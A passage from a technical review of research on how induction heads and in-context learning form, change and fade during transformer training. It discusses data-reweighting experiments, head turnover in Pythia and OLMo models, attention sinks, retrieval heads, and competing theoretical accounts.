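| When the extra weight applied | Effect on induction heads |
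|---|---|
| First 500 steps and steps 1,000–1,500 | Late or unstable formation |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Much as in the unaltered run |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Earlier formation, from about step 5,000 |

More repetition is therefore not always better, and the same tokens can hold back a head at one stage and strengthen it at another. Influence measurements from the unaltered run matched this pattern. Learning one repeated token did less to help with others in the early windows and helped increasingly in the late windows. These results come from one small model, and multiplying the loss by four is a strong intervention, so the exact boundaries may not carry over.

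The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm scores every sample against a single set of weights. If the samples arrive in random order, the influential ones will be spread evenly over training, however sensitive the model is at each stage. Their replacement experiment also tested samples from different stages on the model at the same stage. They therefore tested whether the text differs between stages, whereas Lee and colleagues tested whether the model's response to the text does. The timing also fits, since Chen and colleagues added their duplicated samples not long before the heads became strong.

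### Susceptibilities

A third method identifies which parts of a trained model respond to which patterns in the data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrow the term susceptibility from physics, where it means how strongly a material responds to an outside field. In their version, the field is a slight change in the mix of training data, such as more computer code, and the response is a change in one attention head.

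For a head C and a text x followed by the token y, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here L is the overall loss, ℓ_xy is the loss on this token, and φ_C is how much the overall loss changes when only the head's weights move. As in Lee and colleagues' method, the covariance is taken over weight settings near a checkpoint. After each head's average is subtracted, a negative value suggests that the head helps the model predict y after x, while a positive value suggests that it works against that prediction.

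The team calculated these values for a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3 million weights, then looked for the main patterns in the table of tokens and heads. The method separated the induction circuit from heads that store common word sequences, without any test designed to find induction. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), later work used susceptibilities to follow how the same circuit developed during training.

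Baker and colleagues did not change the training data, so their result is observational. It shows that a trained model's induction heads respond to induction patterns in the data, which one would expect however the heads originated. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes concurrent work in which Wang and Murfet did intervene, using susceptibilities to reweight training tokens. This could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters.

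| Study | What it measured | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Effect of a training sample on one head's ability to do induction | Top samples deleted or duplicated |
| Lee and colleagues | Effect of learning one token on the loss at another, at successive checkpoints | Extra weight on repeated pairs for 500 steps |
| Baker and colleagues | Response of each head to a small shift in the data | None |

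### Do these experiments show that induction heads cause in-context learning?

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning during their interventions. The model gained less from context when they deleted the top samples and more when they duplicated them. They present this as direct causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads underlie in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than the two appearing at the same time in training, because the team changed the training data and could move the measures of both up and down.

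But the team changed the training text rather than the heads themselves. They chose samples for their effect on one head, but the gradients from those samples reach every weight in the model. Repeated XML could therefore improve copying by some other route, and the gain from context would rise even if the induction heads contributed little. Ordinary copying heads are one candidate. Olsson and colleagues thought them an unlikely alternative, but only in two-layer attention-only models, and Pythia models have at least six layers as well as MLPs. Repetitive text could also strengthen a general ability to combine layers, so the shared-cause objection, which Chen and colleagues do not rule out, applies here too.

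Their measure of in-context learning is another difficulty. They subtract the average loss over roughly the first 50 tokens from the loss at the 500th, whereas Olsson and colleagues subtract the loss at the 50th token alone. The first few tokens are the hardest to predict, so their measure also changes when the model gets better or worse at predicting text with almost no context.

A more direct test, which Chen and colleagues did not run, would add the same repetitive samples while holding the induction heads' outputs fixed, as Singh and colleagues did with parts of their small network. If the gain from context still grew, some other mechanism would have to be responsible.

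Şahin and colleagues removed most of the reason for a model to learn copying. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on 41.7 billion tokens, but left out the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. In "Anna Berg met Tom. Anna Berg", the second "Berg" would not count toward the loss. This removed 31.7 percent of the tokens from the loss. They compared this model with an otherwise identical one trained on the full loss.

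After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 13.3 percent for the altered model and 93.5 percent for a third model with the same number of tokens left out at random. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the altered model, only one head did, and it took about 1,800 steps.

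The altered model also lacked the usual jump in the gain from context, and its score got worse during training. This is a much larger change than Chen and colleagues produced, and it supports the link between learning to copy and the in-context learning score. But that link may be narrow. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump either, and the two models did not differ significantly. The standard score therefore mostly measures copying, so its rise alongside induction heads is little evidence about other ways of using context.

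Few-shot learning gave a similar result. The team tested both models on 34 tasks in which the answer generally has to come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. The altered model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6 percent. When the team kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, 22.1 percent to 15.1 percent. Both models began to solve these tasks at about the same point in training.

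These averages are low, and the main comparison uses only one run of each model, although two further runs and a pair of larger models showed similar trends. The altered training also gave the model a reason to avoid copying, beyond removing a reason to copy, because the tokens that still counted after a repeated "Anna" were never ones that had followed "Anna" before. In the altered model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. Because the change again affected the whole model, the comparison cannot show what the one remaining strong prefix-matching head contributed.

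## Billion-parameter models after induction heads have formed

Most experiments on how induction heads form end soon after the heads appear, but training goes on for much longer. The billion-parameter model Pythia 1B has strong induction heads within the first 2 percent of its 300 billion training tokens. Olsson and colleagues warned that the in-context learning score could stay constant while the mechanism behind it changed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked for such changes by examining every attention head of three models at up to ten checkpoints each. All three models had strong induction heads early in training and still had some at the end, but many of the individual heads were different.

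The other two models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMo 1B trained on about 3 trillion tokens and OLMoE on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 MLPs but uses only eight of them for any one token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights are active at a time. Pythia 1B has 128 attention heads, and the two Ai2 models have 256 each.

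### How the screen picks out induction heads

Each model reads 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a pair of random tokens, A and B, and ends with a second A. An induction head should attend from the final A to B. Xu divides the head's attention to B by a baseline for attention to an arbitrary position and calls the ratio selectivity. A head passes the screen if its selectivity is at least 50×.

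A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), defines the baseline as 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, the baseline is about 0.4 percent, so 50× would be about 20 percent of the head's attention. But this formula caps selectivity at 255×, and the paper reports 585× for one head's attention to the first token. The actual baseline is probably the head's average attention to the other positions. A head would then need about 16 percent of its attention on B to reach 50×, or less if the average leaves out the first token, where many heads put most of their attention.

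The 50× threshold comes from an ablation in a smaller model, Pythia 410M. Eleven of its 384 heads scored at least 50×, and switching off all eleven cut its accuracy on the test from 3.7 percent to zero. Xu then applied the same threshold to the billion-parameter models and checked afterwards how well it fit. Switching off the heads above 50× produced 94 to 100 percent of the drop obtainable with lower thresholds. To check for chance effects, the companion paper also measures selectivity for a random position instead of B. In Pythia 1B, 99 percent of these values stayed below about 2× at each of five checkpoints, although isolated values reached several hundred.

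### Heads that join and heads that drop out

At least three heads passed the screen by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 20 billion in OLMoE and 23 billion in OLMo 1B. The finished models have three, four and three such heads, respectively.

Xu compares the final heads with every head that passes at the first checkpoint where any head does. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 0.33 for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 for OLMoE. Together with the heads that the preprint names, these fractions imply the following counts.

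| Model | Early set | Dropped out | Joined later | Final set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 |

In OLMoE, the selectivities of the two strongest early heads fell from 165× and 156× to 3× and 1× by the end of training, so these heads ended up attending to B hardly more than to any other token. Another head rose from 25× to 165×. In Pythia 1B, two heads had nearly equal selectivities of 172× and 164× at 6 billion tokens. One finished at 182× and the other fell to around the threshold, while a head outside the early set reached 113×.

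The overlap is about the same in all three models, but for different reasons. OLMo 1B lost no heads, so its low overlap comes entirely from two added heads, one of which only just passed the 50× threshold, at 56×. Pythia 1B and OLMoE lost some heads and gained others, but the turnover was partial, since two of Pythia's three final heads were already in the early set. The low overlap doesn't depend on the choice of 50×, because it stays between 0.2 and 0.5 for any threshold from 30× to 100×.

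Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had found something similar for other kinds of heads. One of their tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Models do this partly with name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, one head took on this role after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head that predicted the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that behaviour just as another head gained it. Performance hardly changed. The team then measured how much each step of the name task contributed to the answer at successive checkpoints, and found that the steps kept their importance while the heads changed.

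They also found that circuits in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, tended to keep more of the same parts from one checkpoint to the next. Results from small models may therefore overstate turnover in large ones. Xu reports no turnover in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights. The model trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text and then on a different web collection, and the same five heads passed the screen before and after the switch. The second stretch was short and the two collections were similar, so this is weak evidence about what happens over trillions of tokens.

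Xu concludes that the induction function is stable and only the heads change. The selectivity scores support this, but accuracy on the test fits it less well. Switching off three early heads in Pythia 1B at 6 billion tokens lowered its accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2 percent. The finished model's accuracy is 4.05 percent. OLMoE's figures point to a similar decline, from at least 10.3 percent to 4.8 percent.

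Some part of the fully trained Pythia model may be suppressing the correct answer. When Xu switched off random heads in the same layers, accuracy rose to 8 percent on average over eight draws, and to 36 percent in another draw. The cause could be heads that lower the logit of the repeated token, which Olsson and colleagues saw in their larger models. But switching off the most likely candidates on their own did not reproduce the increase.

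### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so the head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads then attend to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues named this behaviour the attention sink and used it to let models process very long streams of text. An ordinary induction head does this when the current token has not occurred before, while a sink head does it almost all the time.

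Xu classifies a head as a sink if it attends most to the first token and gives that token at least 30 times the baseline attention. By this definition, sinks make up 58 percent of the heads in the finished Pythia 1B, 81 percent in OLMo 1B and 76 percent in OLMoE. Most of them appear much later than the induction heads. The table shows the first sampled checkpoint, in billions of tokens, at which each model reached each milestone.

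| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Sinks are 10 percent of heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| Sinks are 50 percent of heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |

In the two Ai2 models, half of all heads had become sinks after 11 and 21 times as many tokens as it took to form the first three induction heads. The gap depends on the milestone, since a tenth of the heads in OLMoE were sinks after only twice as many tokens. The separation is clearer in OLMo 1B, where sinks made up only 7 percent of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70 percent at the next checkpoint, 264 billion. Pythia 1B reached the first two milestones at the same checkpoint, so its checkpoints can't separate them. The preprint concludes that induction heads and sinks form in two distinct transitions, but this is well supported only for OLMo 1B.

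Sinks never appeared in the first two layers of any model. They started in the middle layers and spread outwards, and the third layer was among the last to gain any. Xu suggests that a head can only use the first token as a sink once earlier layers have mixed information from several positions, but did not test this.

The jump in OLMo 1B contrasts with a gradual rise in OLMoE. Xu attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, reasoning that both models trained on a web collection called DCLM. But the repository for OLMo 1B, Ai2's *OLMo-1B-0724-hf*, lists a different dataset, Dolma. If the two models trained on different text, the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the data.

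### What becomes of a former induction head

A head with low selectivity no longer attends to B, but it might still contribute to the prediction in another way. Xu therefore set the outputs of groups of heads to zero and measured the change in accuracy. Later heads can respond to the missing output, so the measured change also includes contributions that pass through them. For comparison, Xu did the same with four to eight random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in percentage points.

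| Heads switched off | At the early checkpoint | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, early heads that dropped out | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, early heads that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

Pythia's three early heads were important at first but made no difference at the end, by which time all of them had become attention sinks. OLMoE's early heads still mattered after they stopped attending to B, because the two strongest had become duplicate-token heads. A duplicate-token head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence, so at the second A it attends to the first A instead of to B.

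The clearest comparison is within OLMoE. At the end of training, switching off one former induction head that had become a sink lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off another that had become a duplicate-token head lowered it by 3.1 points, from 4.8 percent. A third head had been a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never passed the induction screen. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

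Finding the earlier A is also the first step in the GPT-2 version of the induction circuit, so the former induction heads in OLMoE may have moved to a different part of the same circuit. They are in layers 6 and 7, early enough that they could feed two of the four final induction heads, which are in layers 9 and 12. Xu did not trace the connection, and this outcome appeared in only one model. A screen based only on attention to B will miss heads of this kind.

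According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), some early induction heads can also become function vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown by the examples in a prompt.

All the final ablations depend on a test that the models almost always fail. When accuracy is near 4 percent, removing a head group can lower it by at most about 4 points, and removing random groups can change it by more than that. Xu therefore compares each result with several random sets instead of one. OLMo 1B is right only 1 percent of the time, too rarely for the test to be very informative. The companion paper provides some support from ordinary text. At positions where the next token had appeared earlier, switching off OLMoE's four final induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as switching off random heads.

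### Retrieval heads near two trillion tokens

Models also use earlier text through retrieval heads, which find a particular piece of information in a long context and copy it when the model needs it to answer a question. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) mainly studies how these heads depend on the way models encode position, but it also follows them through 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a larger Ai2 model with 1,024 heads.

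In the test, the model must give a passphrase that appears in a long stretch of book text, in the sentence "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters. A head counts as a retrieval head if its strongest attention at the answer position falls on that sentence in more than a tenth of the samples. Unlike an induction head, a retrieval head does not have to match a repeated token, and the two groups need not contain the same heads.

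OLMo-2 had roughly 100 retrieval heads from 84 billion to about 2 trillion tokens. The number then abruptly rose about 3.5-fold and stayed mostly between 300 and 449. This rise came about a hundred times later in training than the first induction heads in OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads are absent at initialisation and crystallise late in training, but the data don't establish when the first ones formed, because about a hundred were already present at the first checkpoint examined.

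The evidence for a sudden change is observational and comes from a single training run, so something in that run's schedule or data could have caused the increase. As the count rose, the average size of the weights that produce the heads' queries fell (r = −0.75), and Bayram declines to say which change came first. The count also dropped briefly to 112 late in training, at step 700,000, so it can fluctuate a great deal between checkpoints.

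The paper ablates heads only in finished models. Switching off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 7B reduced accuracy on the passphrase task from 100 percent to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. This shows that the heads matter in the finished model, but not that the model became better at finding information when their number rose, or that the additional heads are necessary. The count of 87 is puzzling because it is close to the level before the increase. Ai2's *OLMo* repository describes a second training stage on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, and all 45 checkpoints come from the first stage. Either many heads lost the behaviour in the second stage or the two counts are not comparable.

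Xu's case for turnover is stronger in that it includes ablations both early and late in training, but Bayram's checkpoints are much denser. Both studies' results depend on how a head's role is defined. When Bayram replaced the attention test with a stricter measure of copying, the new set of heads had an overlap of only 0.47 with the old set in the same finished OLMo-2 model, and 0.22 in Qwen2.5, a model from another family. That is roughly the overlap between the early and final induction heads in Xu's study. Changing the definition can therefore alter the list of heads about as much as most of a training run does.

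### What public checkpoints leave out

Researchers outside the companies that train large models usually have to work with published checkpoints, which are sparse around the time induction heads form. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, but none between steps 512 and 1,000 (1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens), and only one every 1,000 steps after that.

The preprint's date of 6 billion tokens for Pythia 1B comes from an even coarser selection of checkpoints, which jumps from 1.1 to 6.3 billion. In a separate check of the selectivity baseline, Xu also measured step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), where the strongest head already scored 125×. The first induction head therefore appeared between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, in the gap between two public checkpoints. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues, who saw induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models, and with the formula of Aoyama and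 colleagues, which puts the start of the rise at about 820 million. Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens came from other models, trained differently.

OLMo 1B's first public checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens, and OLMoE's is at 20 billion. OLMoE already had five induction heads at that checkpoint, so its "early set" is the first set that anyone outside Ai2 can see. Some heads could have formed and disappeared before then. The spacing between sampled checkpoints was a choice, since Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* announced a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. Ai2 has since published a finer record of early training for a newer model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 (*Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*). In Pythia or OLMo 1B, 1,000 steps is about 2 billion tokens, which is as long as Pythia takes to form its first strong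 induction head.

Sparse checkpoints also weaken the preprint's claim that a head's outputs become more varied before the head starts to attend to B. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, output variety jumped at 0.5 billion tokens, while selectivity was only 4× at 1.1 billion and 172× at 6.3 billion. Xu calls this a twelvefold lead, but the head could have crossed the selectivity threshold at any point between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the lead might be as little as twofold.

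Each model was also trained only once. In the companion paper, a model with 51 million weights was trained six times from different random starts, and each run used a different group of heads to look up a code word. Xu therefore makes claims about how much turnover there is, but does not expect the same heads to change roles in another run.

The preprint has a single author, and some of its token counts conflict. Its turnover analysis puts OLMo 1B's first induction head at about 10 billion tokens, but another table has one of the three final heads in place by 2 billion and two by 10 billion. If two were in place when the early set was measured, the early and final sets would overlap by two thirds. Xu also reports no attention sinks in OLMo through 52 billion tokens in one passage and a first sink at 10 billion in another. The turnover in Pythia and OLMoE doesn't depend on these counts, but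 an independent replication would be valuable.

### Which heads the phase change accounts for

Turnover does little to weaken the claim that the same kind of circuit operates early and late in training. The finished models still depend on previous-token heads as well as induction heads. When Xu switched off the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads, accuracy on the induction test fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.3 percent in OLMoE, although switching off random heads in OLMoE also lowered it to 1.3 percent. Experiments that use smeared keys, clamping or altered data to study why this circuit forms therefore remain relevant to the finished model.

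The phase change does not fully explain why every head in the finished model does induction. Pythia 1B's late head reached 113× after other heads could already continue repeated patterns, so something else must have led training to recruit it. It may have formed to correct the mistakes of earlier heads, as later heads may have done in Singh and colleagues' small network, or it may have taken over as earlier heads became sinks.

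Barez and colleagues point out that an ablation shows only what a model needs at one checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, three heads that supplied at least 10 points of accuracy early in training would look unimportant if ablated only at the end. To learn whether the late heads depend on the early ones, researchers would have to train such a model again with the early heads disabled and see whether the late ones still form.

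## Small models in which in-context learning appears and then fades

Pythia 1B and OLMoE lost individual induction heads during training, but other heads took over their function. In some small models, in-context learning itself disappears while the training loss continues to fall. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to report this as a general pattern.

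### A task with two solutions

Their transformers classified Omniglot characters, as in the 2024 clamping experiments, but each character class kept the same label throughout training. Each sequence had eight image-label pairs, followed by a query image for the model to label. Three of the pairs came from the query's class and three from one other class, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing the most frequent label. Either in-context or in-weights learning could solve every training sequence.

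The team used two tests to tell the strategies apart. To test in-context learning, they randomly relabelled the classes in the prompt 0 and 1, so the weights held no useful information and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. To test in-weights learning, they left the query's class out of the prompt.

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues trained in the same setting for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then slowly disappeared, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose gradually. Chan and colleagues had already seen some fading when part of the training data had no useful examples in the prompt, but a model has to memorise labels to lower its loss on such data. In Singh and colleagues' runs, the prompt always contained what the model needed.

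How long in-context learning lasts depends on the data and the model:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| 12,800 classes instead of 1,600 | Higher peak, slower fading |
| 20 images per class instead of 10 | Higher peak, faster fading |
| 160 images per class instead of 20 | Lower peak, faster fading |
| Class frequencies inversely proportional to rank | Much later peak, slow fading |
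| Class frequencies far more skewed | Never appears |
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider residual stream | Higher peak, slower fading |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | No fading within the run |

L2 regularisation adds the squared weights to the loss, which penalises large weights. It preserves in-context learning, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising the labels does. A very strong penalty brought the fading back. Penalising only the attention weights didn't prevent fading, but penalising only the MLPs or the image encoder reduced it. This fits other evidence that MLPs store much of what a model memorises.

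Singh and colleagues suspected that the in-context and in-weights strategies compete for space in the residual stream. A wider stream consistently helped models trained only on in-weights sequences, but not those trained only on in-context sequences, so widening it probably slows fading by reducing competition. Competition doesn't explain why a model would give up a strategy that already works. The team guessed that attention can never match two items perfectly, so a label stored in the weights still gives a slightly lower loss.

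### The strategy that takes over

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. The data had 12,800 classes, and each prompt had only two pairs, one from the query's class. The model shifted from in-context learning to its replacement between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

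In-context learning was replaced by what the team calls context-constrained in-weights learning. The model had stored which label belongs to which character, but could use this almost only to choose between labels in the prompt. When the correct label was absent from the prompt, the trained model predicted it only 0.08 percent of the time, against 0.008 percent for guessing. When the correct label was in the prompt, even next to the wrong image, the model preferred it to the other label 98.7 percent of the time.

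To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the labels in the prompt. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25. The prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks for X's label. A model that relies on the pairs in the prompt answers 25, while one that uses the hybrid strategy answers 24. As training continued, the model shifted from the first kind of answer to the second.

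Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label in the prompt and copy it, but they differ in the first layer. During the in-context phase, first-layer heads act as previous-token heads, attending from each label to the image before it. Later, these heads attend from each label to itself. The team believes the heads then translate the label into a typical representation of its class, which the second layer can match to the query.

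Swapping layers between checkpoints supports this account and shows that the switch took place in the first layer. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, in-context learning rose and fell as before, apart from the initial plateau. When they put the first layer from one checkpoint into all later ones, behaviour stopped changing from that checkpoint on.

### How the slower strategy helps the faster one

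The shared second layer may explain why in-context learning appears at all. The team trained a model on sequences whose labels changed every time, so only in-context learning could work. It got stuck on a long plateau, but the same kind of model had picked up in-context learning quickly on data that allowed both strategies. When the team fixed the second layer and output weights at their values from the end of an ordinary run, the new model also learned quickly.

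But those weights came from a model that had once done in-context learning and might have kept traces of it. In a stricter experiment, the team took the weights from a model trained only on sequences that the hybrid strategy could solve. Weights saved after between 9.8 and 31.5 million training sequences allowed in-context learning to form. Earlier weights were presumably not developed enough, and the team think later ones were too specialised.

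The hybrid strategy can also prevent in-context learning. When the team switched the hybrid-only model to data that allowed both strategies, in-context learning appeared briefly if they switched early, but not if they switched after the hybrid had fully formed. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

Preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token blocked in-context learning, but the hybrid developed much as before, so in-context learning is not a necessary step towards it. In-context learning also did not depend on a few favourable starting weights. When the team disabled the three first-layer heads that had supported it and retrained from the same starting weights, it still emerged, slightly later.

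The two-layer result has limits. In-context learning emerged only with the type of position encoding that learns a separate vector for each position. In one setting with MLPs, it faded and then returned, so it is hard to say which strategy is final.

### A mathematical model of the race

Singh and colleagues extended the product model that they had used to explain why induction heads form abruptly. With single numbers in place of their vectors, and an ideal value of 1 for each product, the loss is

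L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α a²d²

Here a is the first-layer part of in-context learning, d is the first-layer part of the hybrid, and b and c are the second-layer parts that both use. The constant μ gives the hybrid a lasting advantage, and α is the penalty for having both first-layer parts at once. The team set μ and α to 0.1.

1. At the start, all four numbers are near zero and the loss is about 1.1. As in the earlier model, the parts hold each other back, so there is a plateau.
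2. Both strategies need b and c, so progress on either one helps the other. The team made a a vector of 20 entries and d one of 160, and the larger vector learns more slowly. In-context learning therefore forms first. With a, b and c at 1 and d at 0, the loss is 0.1.
3. The first bracket can't fall below μ, so the loss can fall further only if d grows.
4. As d grows, the last term makes a costly. With b and c still at 1, reducing a allows d to rise further, which makes a costlier still. The process ends with a at 0, d at 1 and no loss.

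If μ is 0, the loss is already zero at the end of step 2, so nothing pushes d to grow. In the team's simulations without μ, in-context learning remained.

The team chose the model's constants, so it is not surprising that the model can produce fading. Its value lies in the experiment it suggested. The team reasoned that the hybrid's advantage might come from variation among the images, since in-context learning has to match two different drawings of a character, while the hybrid matches a drawing to a fixed label. They therefore made the relevant image in the prompt identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model. The 12-layer result is weaker because in-context learning had not finished fading in the comparison model.

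### Learning speed, complexity and underfitting

Other accounts disagree about whether the two strategies help each other. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, used a network with one attention layer followed by an MLP. In their simplified version, the MLP memorises labels, the attention layer finds the matching item in the prompt, and the model adds their outputs. Early in training, attention learns at a rate proportional to c₁/N, where N is the number of labelled items in the prompt and c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. With two labels, c₁ starts at about 0.5. Once the MLP gives the right label an average probability of 99 percent, c₁ is 0.01 and attention learns 50 times more slowly than at the start.

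In this account, memorising can only hinder in-context learning. Transplanting the second layer therefore tests this account against coopetition, and the result in the attention-only model favours coopetition. The architecture may explain the difference, since Nguyen and Reddy's network can store labels in a separate MLP. Repeating the transplant in a two-layer model with MLPs, where strategies could either share parts or use separate ones, would show how general each account is.

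Nguyen and Reddy also reproduced fading, but only when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights. The MLP slowly finishes memorising, and the penalty then erodes the attention circuit. This can't be the whole explanation, because in-context learning faded without any penalty in the 2023 experiments.

A second group of accounts explains the order in which solutions appear by a trade-off between fit and complexity. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. When the pool of training rules was moderately varied, the models first used a general method that also works for new rules, then specialised in the rules in the pool. A measure of the models' complexity supported the view that training favours the simpler solution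 first and the more complex, better-fitting one later.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula for the log odds that a model prefers memorising after N training steps:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

ΔL is the memorising solution's advantage in average loss, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. The constants α and γ are fitted, and this α is unrelated to the one in the race model. Early in training, C dominates and the model generalises. Memorising takes over when η passes zero, at

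N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were one half, doubling the complexity penalty would make in-context learning last four times as long. With three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted the behaviour of transformers on three kinds of synthetic task. It also reproduced the earlier shift to memorising in models with wider MLPs. But it describes which solution a model's outputs resemble and doesn't identify the parts of the model that produce them.

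Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a different reason why generalisation comes first. They found that even kernel regression, which has fixed features and can't form circuits, first generalises and then memorises on the linear-rule task. The memorising solution is a sum of simple and more complicated terms. The simple terms depend on the average and spread of the training rules, and together they come close to the general method. The complicated terms depend on finer irregularities in those rules. A learner that fits the simple terms first will therefore generalise for as long as it underfits.

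They tested this in 12-layer transformers, always with 256 training rules. They kept the average and spread of the rules the same but changed their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a bell curve's. Models trained on an ordinary pool of rules memorised it. Models whose pool had 0.3 times the usual excess or deficit in kurtosis memorised it later, and models whose pool had no excess or deficit kept generalising throughout training.

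This result is a problem for any account that measures complexity by the number of rules to store, because that number was the same in every run. The small differences in how well memorising could perform don't explain the timing either. A finer measure of complexity might fit the result, and Wurgaft and colleagues consider their simple measure a crucial limitation. The experiment does not refute coopetition, which concerns how two circuits interact in a different task.

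Researchers also disagree about whether varied data can prevent fading or only postpones it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each item depends on the one before, with the probabilities set by one of K tables. Below a first threshold for K, the model memorises the tables without first developing an induction head. Above it, an induction head forms and is then replaced by memorising, but more slowly as K approaches a second threshold. The time the induction head lasts grows roughly as one over the square of the distance between K and that second threshold, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the time.

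Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to competing learning speeds and the second to a limit on how many tables the network can encode and retrieve. When K is above the second threshold, they expect the induction head to last indefinitely, though they are partly extrapolating from the measured times.

In their circuit, the first layer still attends to the previous item after the switch, but the second layer stops attending to matches and spreads its attention widely. In Singh and colleagues' circuit, the first layer changes instead. The part of the circuit that the strategies share therefore depends on the task.

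### Has in-context learning faded in language models?

None of these studies shows fading in a language model trained on natural text. The 2023 experiments came closest by replacing the images with token embeddings from LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, grouped into 3,200 classes. In-context learning faded in all eight datasets made this way, but the models still learned labelled pairs rather than text. Singh and colleagues suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language may delay fading, which could be why nobody had documented it in large language models.

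The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues' models stayed constant, with no sign of fading either. Natural text should also protect in-context learning more than these tasks do, because the weights can't supply some of what a model must predict, such as the surname of a new character in a novel. For familiar names, however, a model could switch from using the prompt to using its memory without changing the score much. Pythia 1B's falling accuracy on random pairs resembles fading, but Xu did not test whether the model had switched to stored knowledge. Swapping familiar facts in the prompt at successive checkpoints, as Singh and colleagues swapped labels, would be a more direct test.

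### Why a mechanism appears and why it lasts

In the attention-only model, in-context learning appeared partly because a slower strategy was building a second layer that in-context learning could also use. That strategy later displaced it, so an explanation of why in-context learning formed can't also explain why it would persist. In-context learning appeared whether or not the images in the prompt and the query were identical, but it lasted only when they were.

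The same distinction applies to induction heads in language models. Experiments that change how often pairs repeat, or remove repetitive documents, show what speeds up or delays the formation of the heads. To find out what maintains the heads, researchers would have to intervene after the heads have formed, for example by continuing to train on text with few repeated pairs and measuring whether the heads decay.

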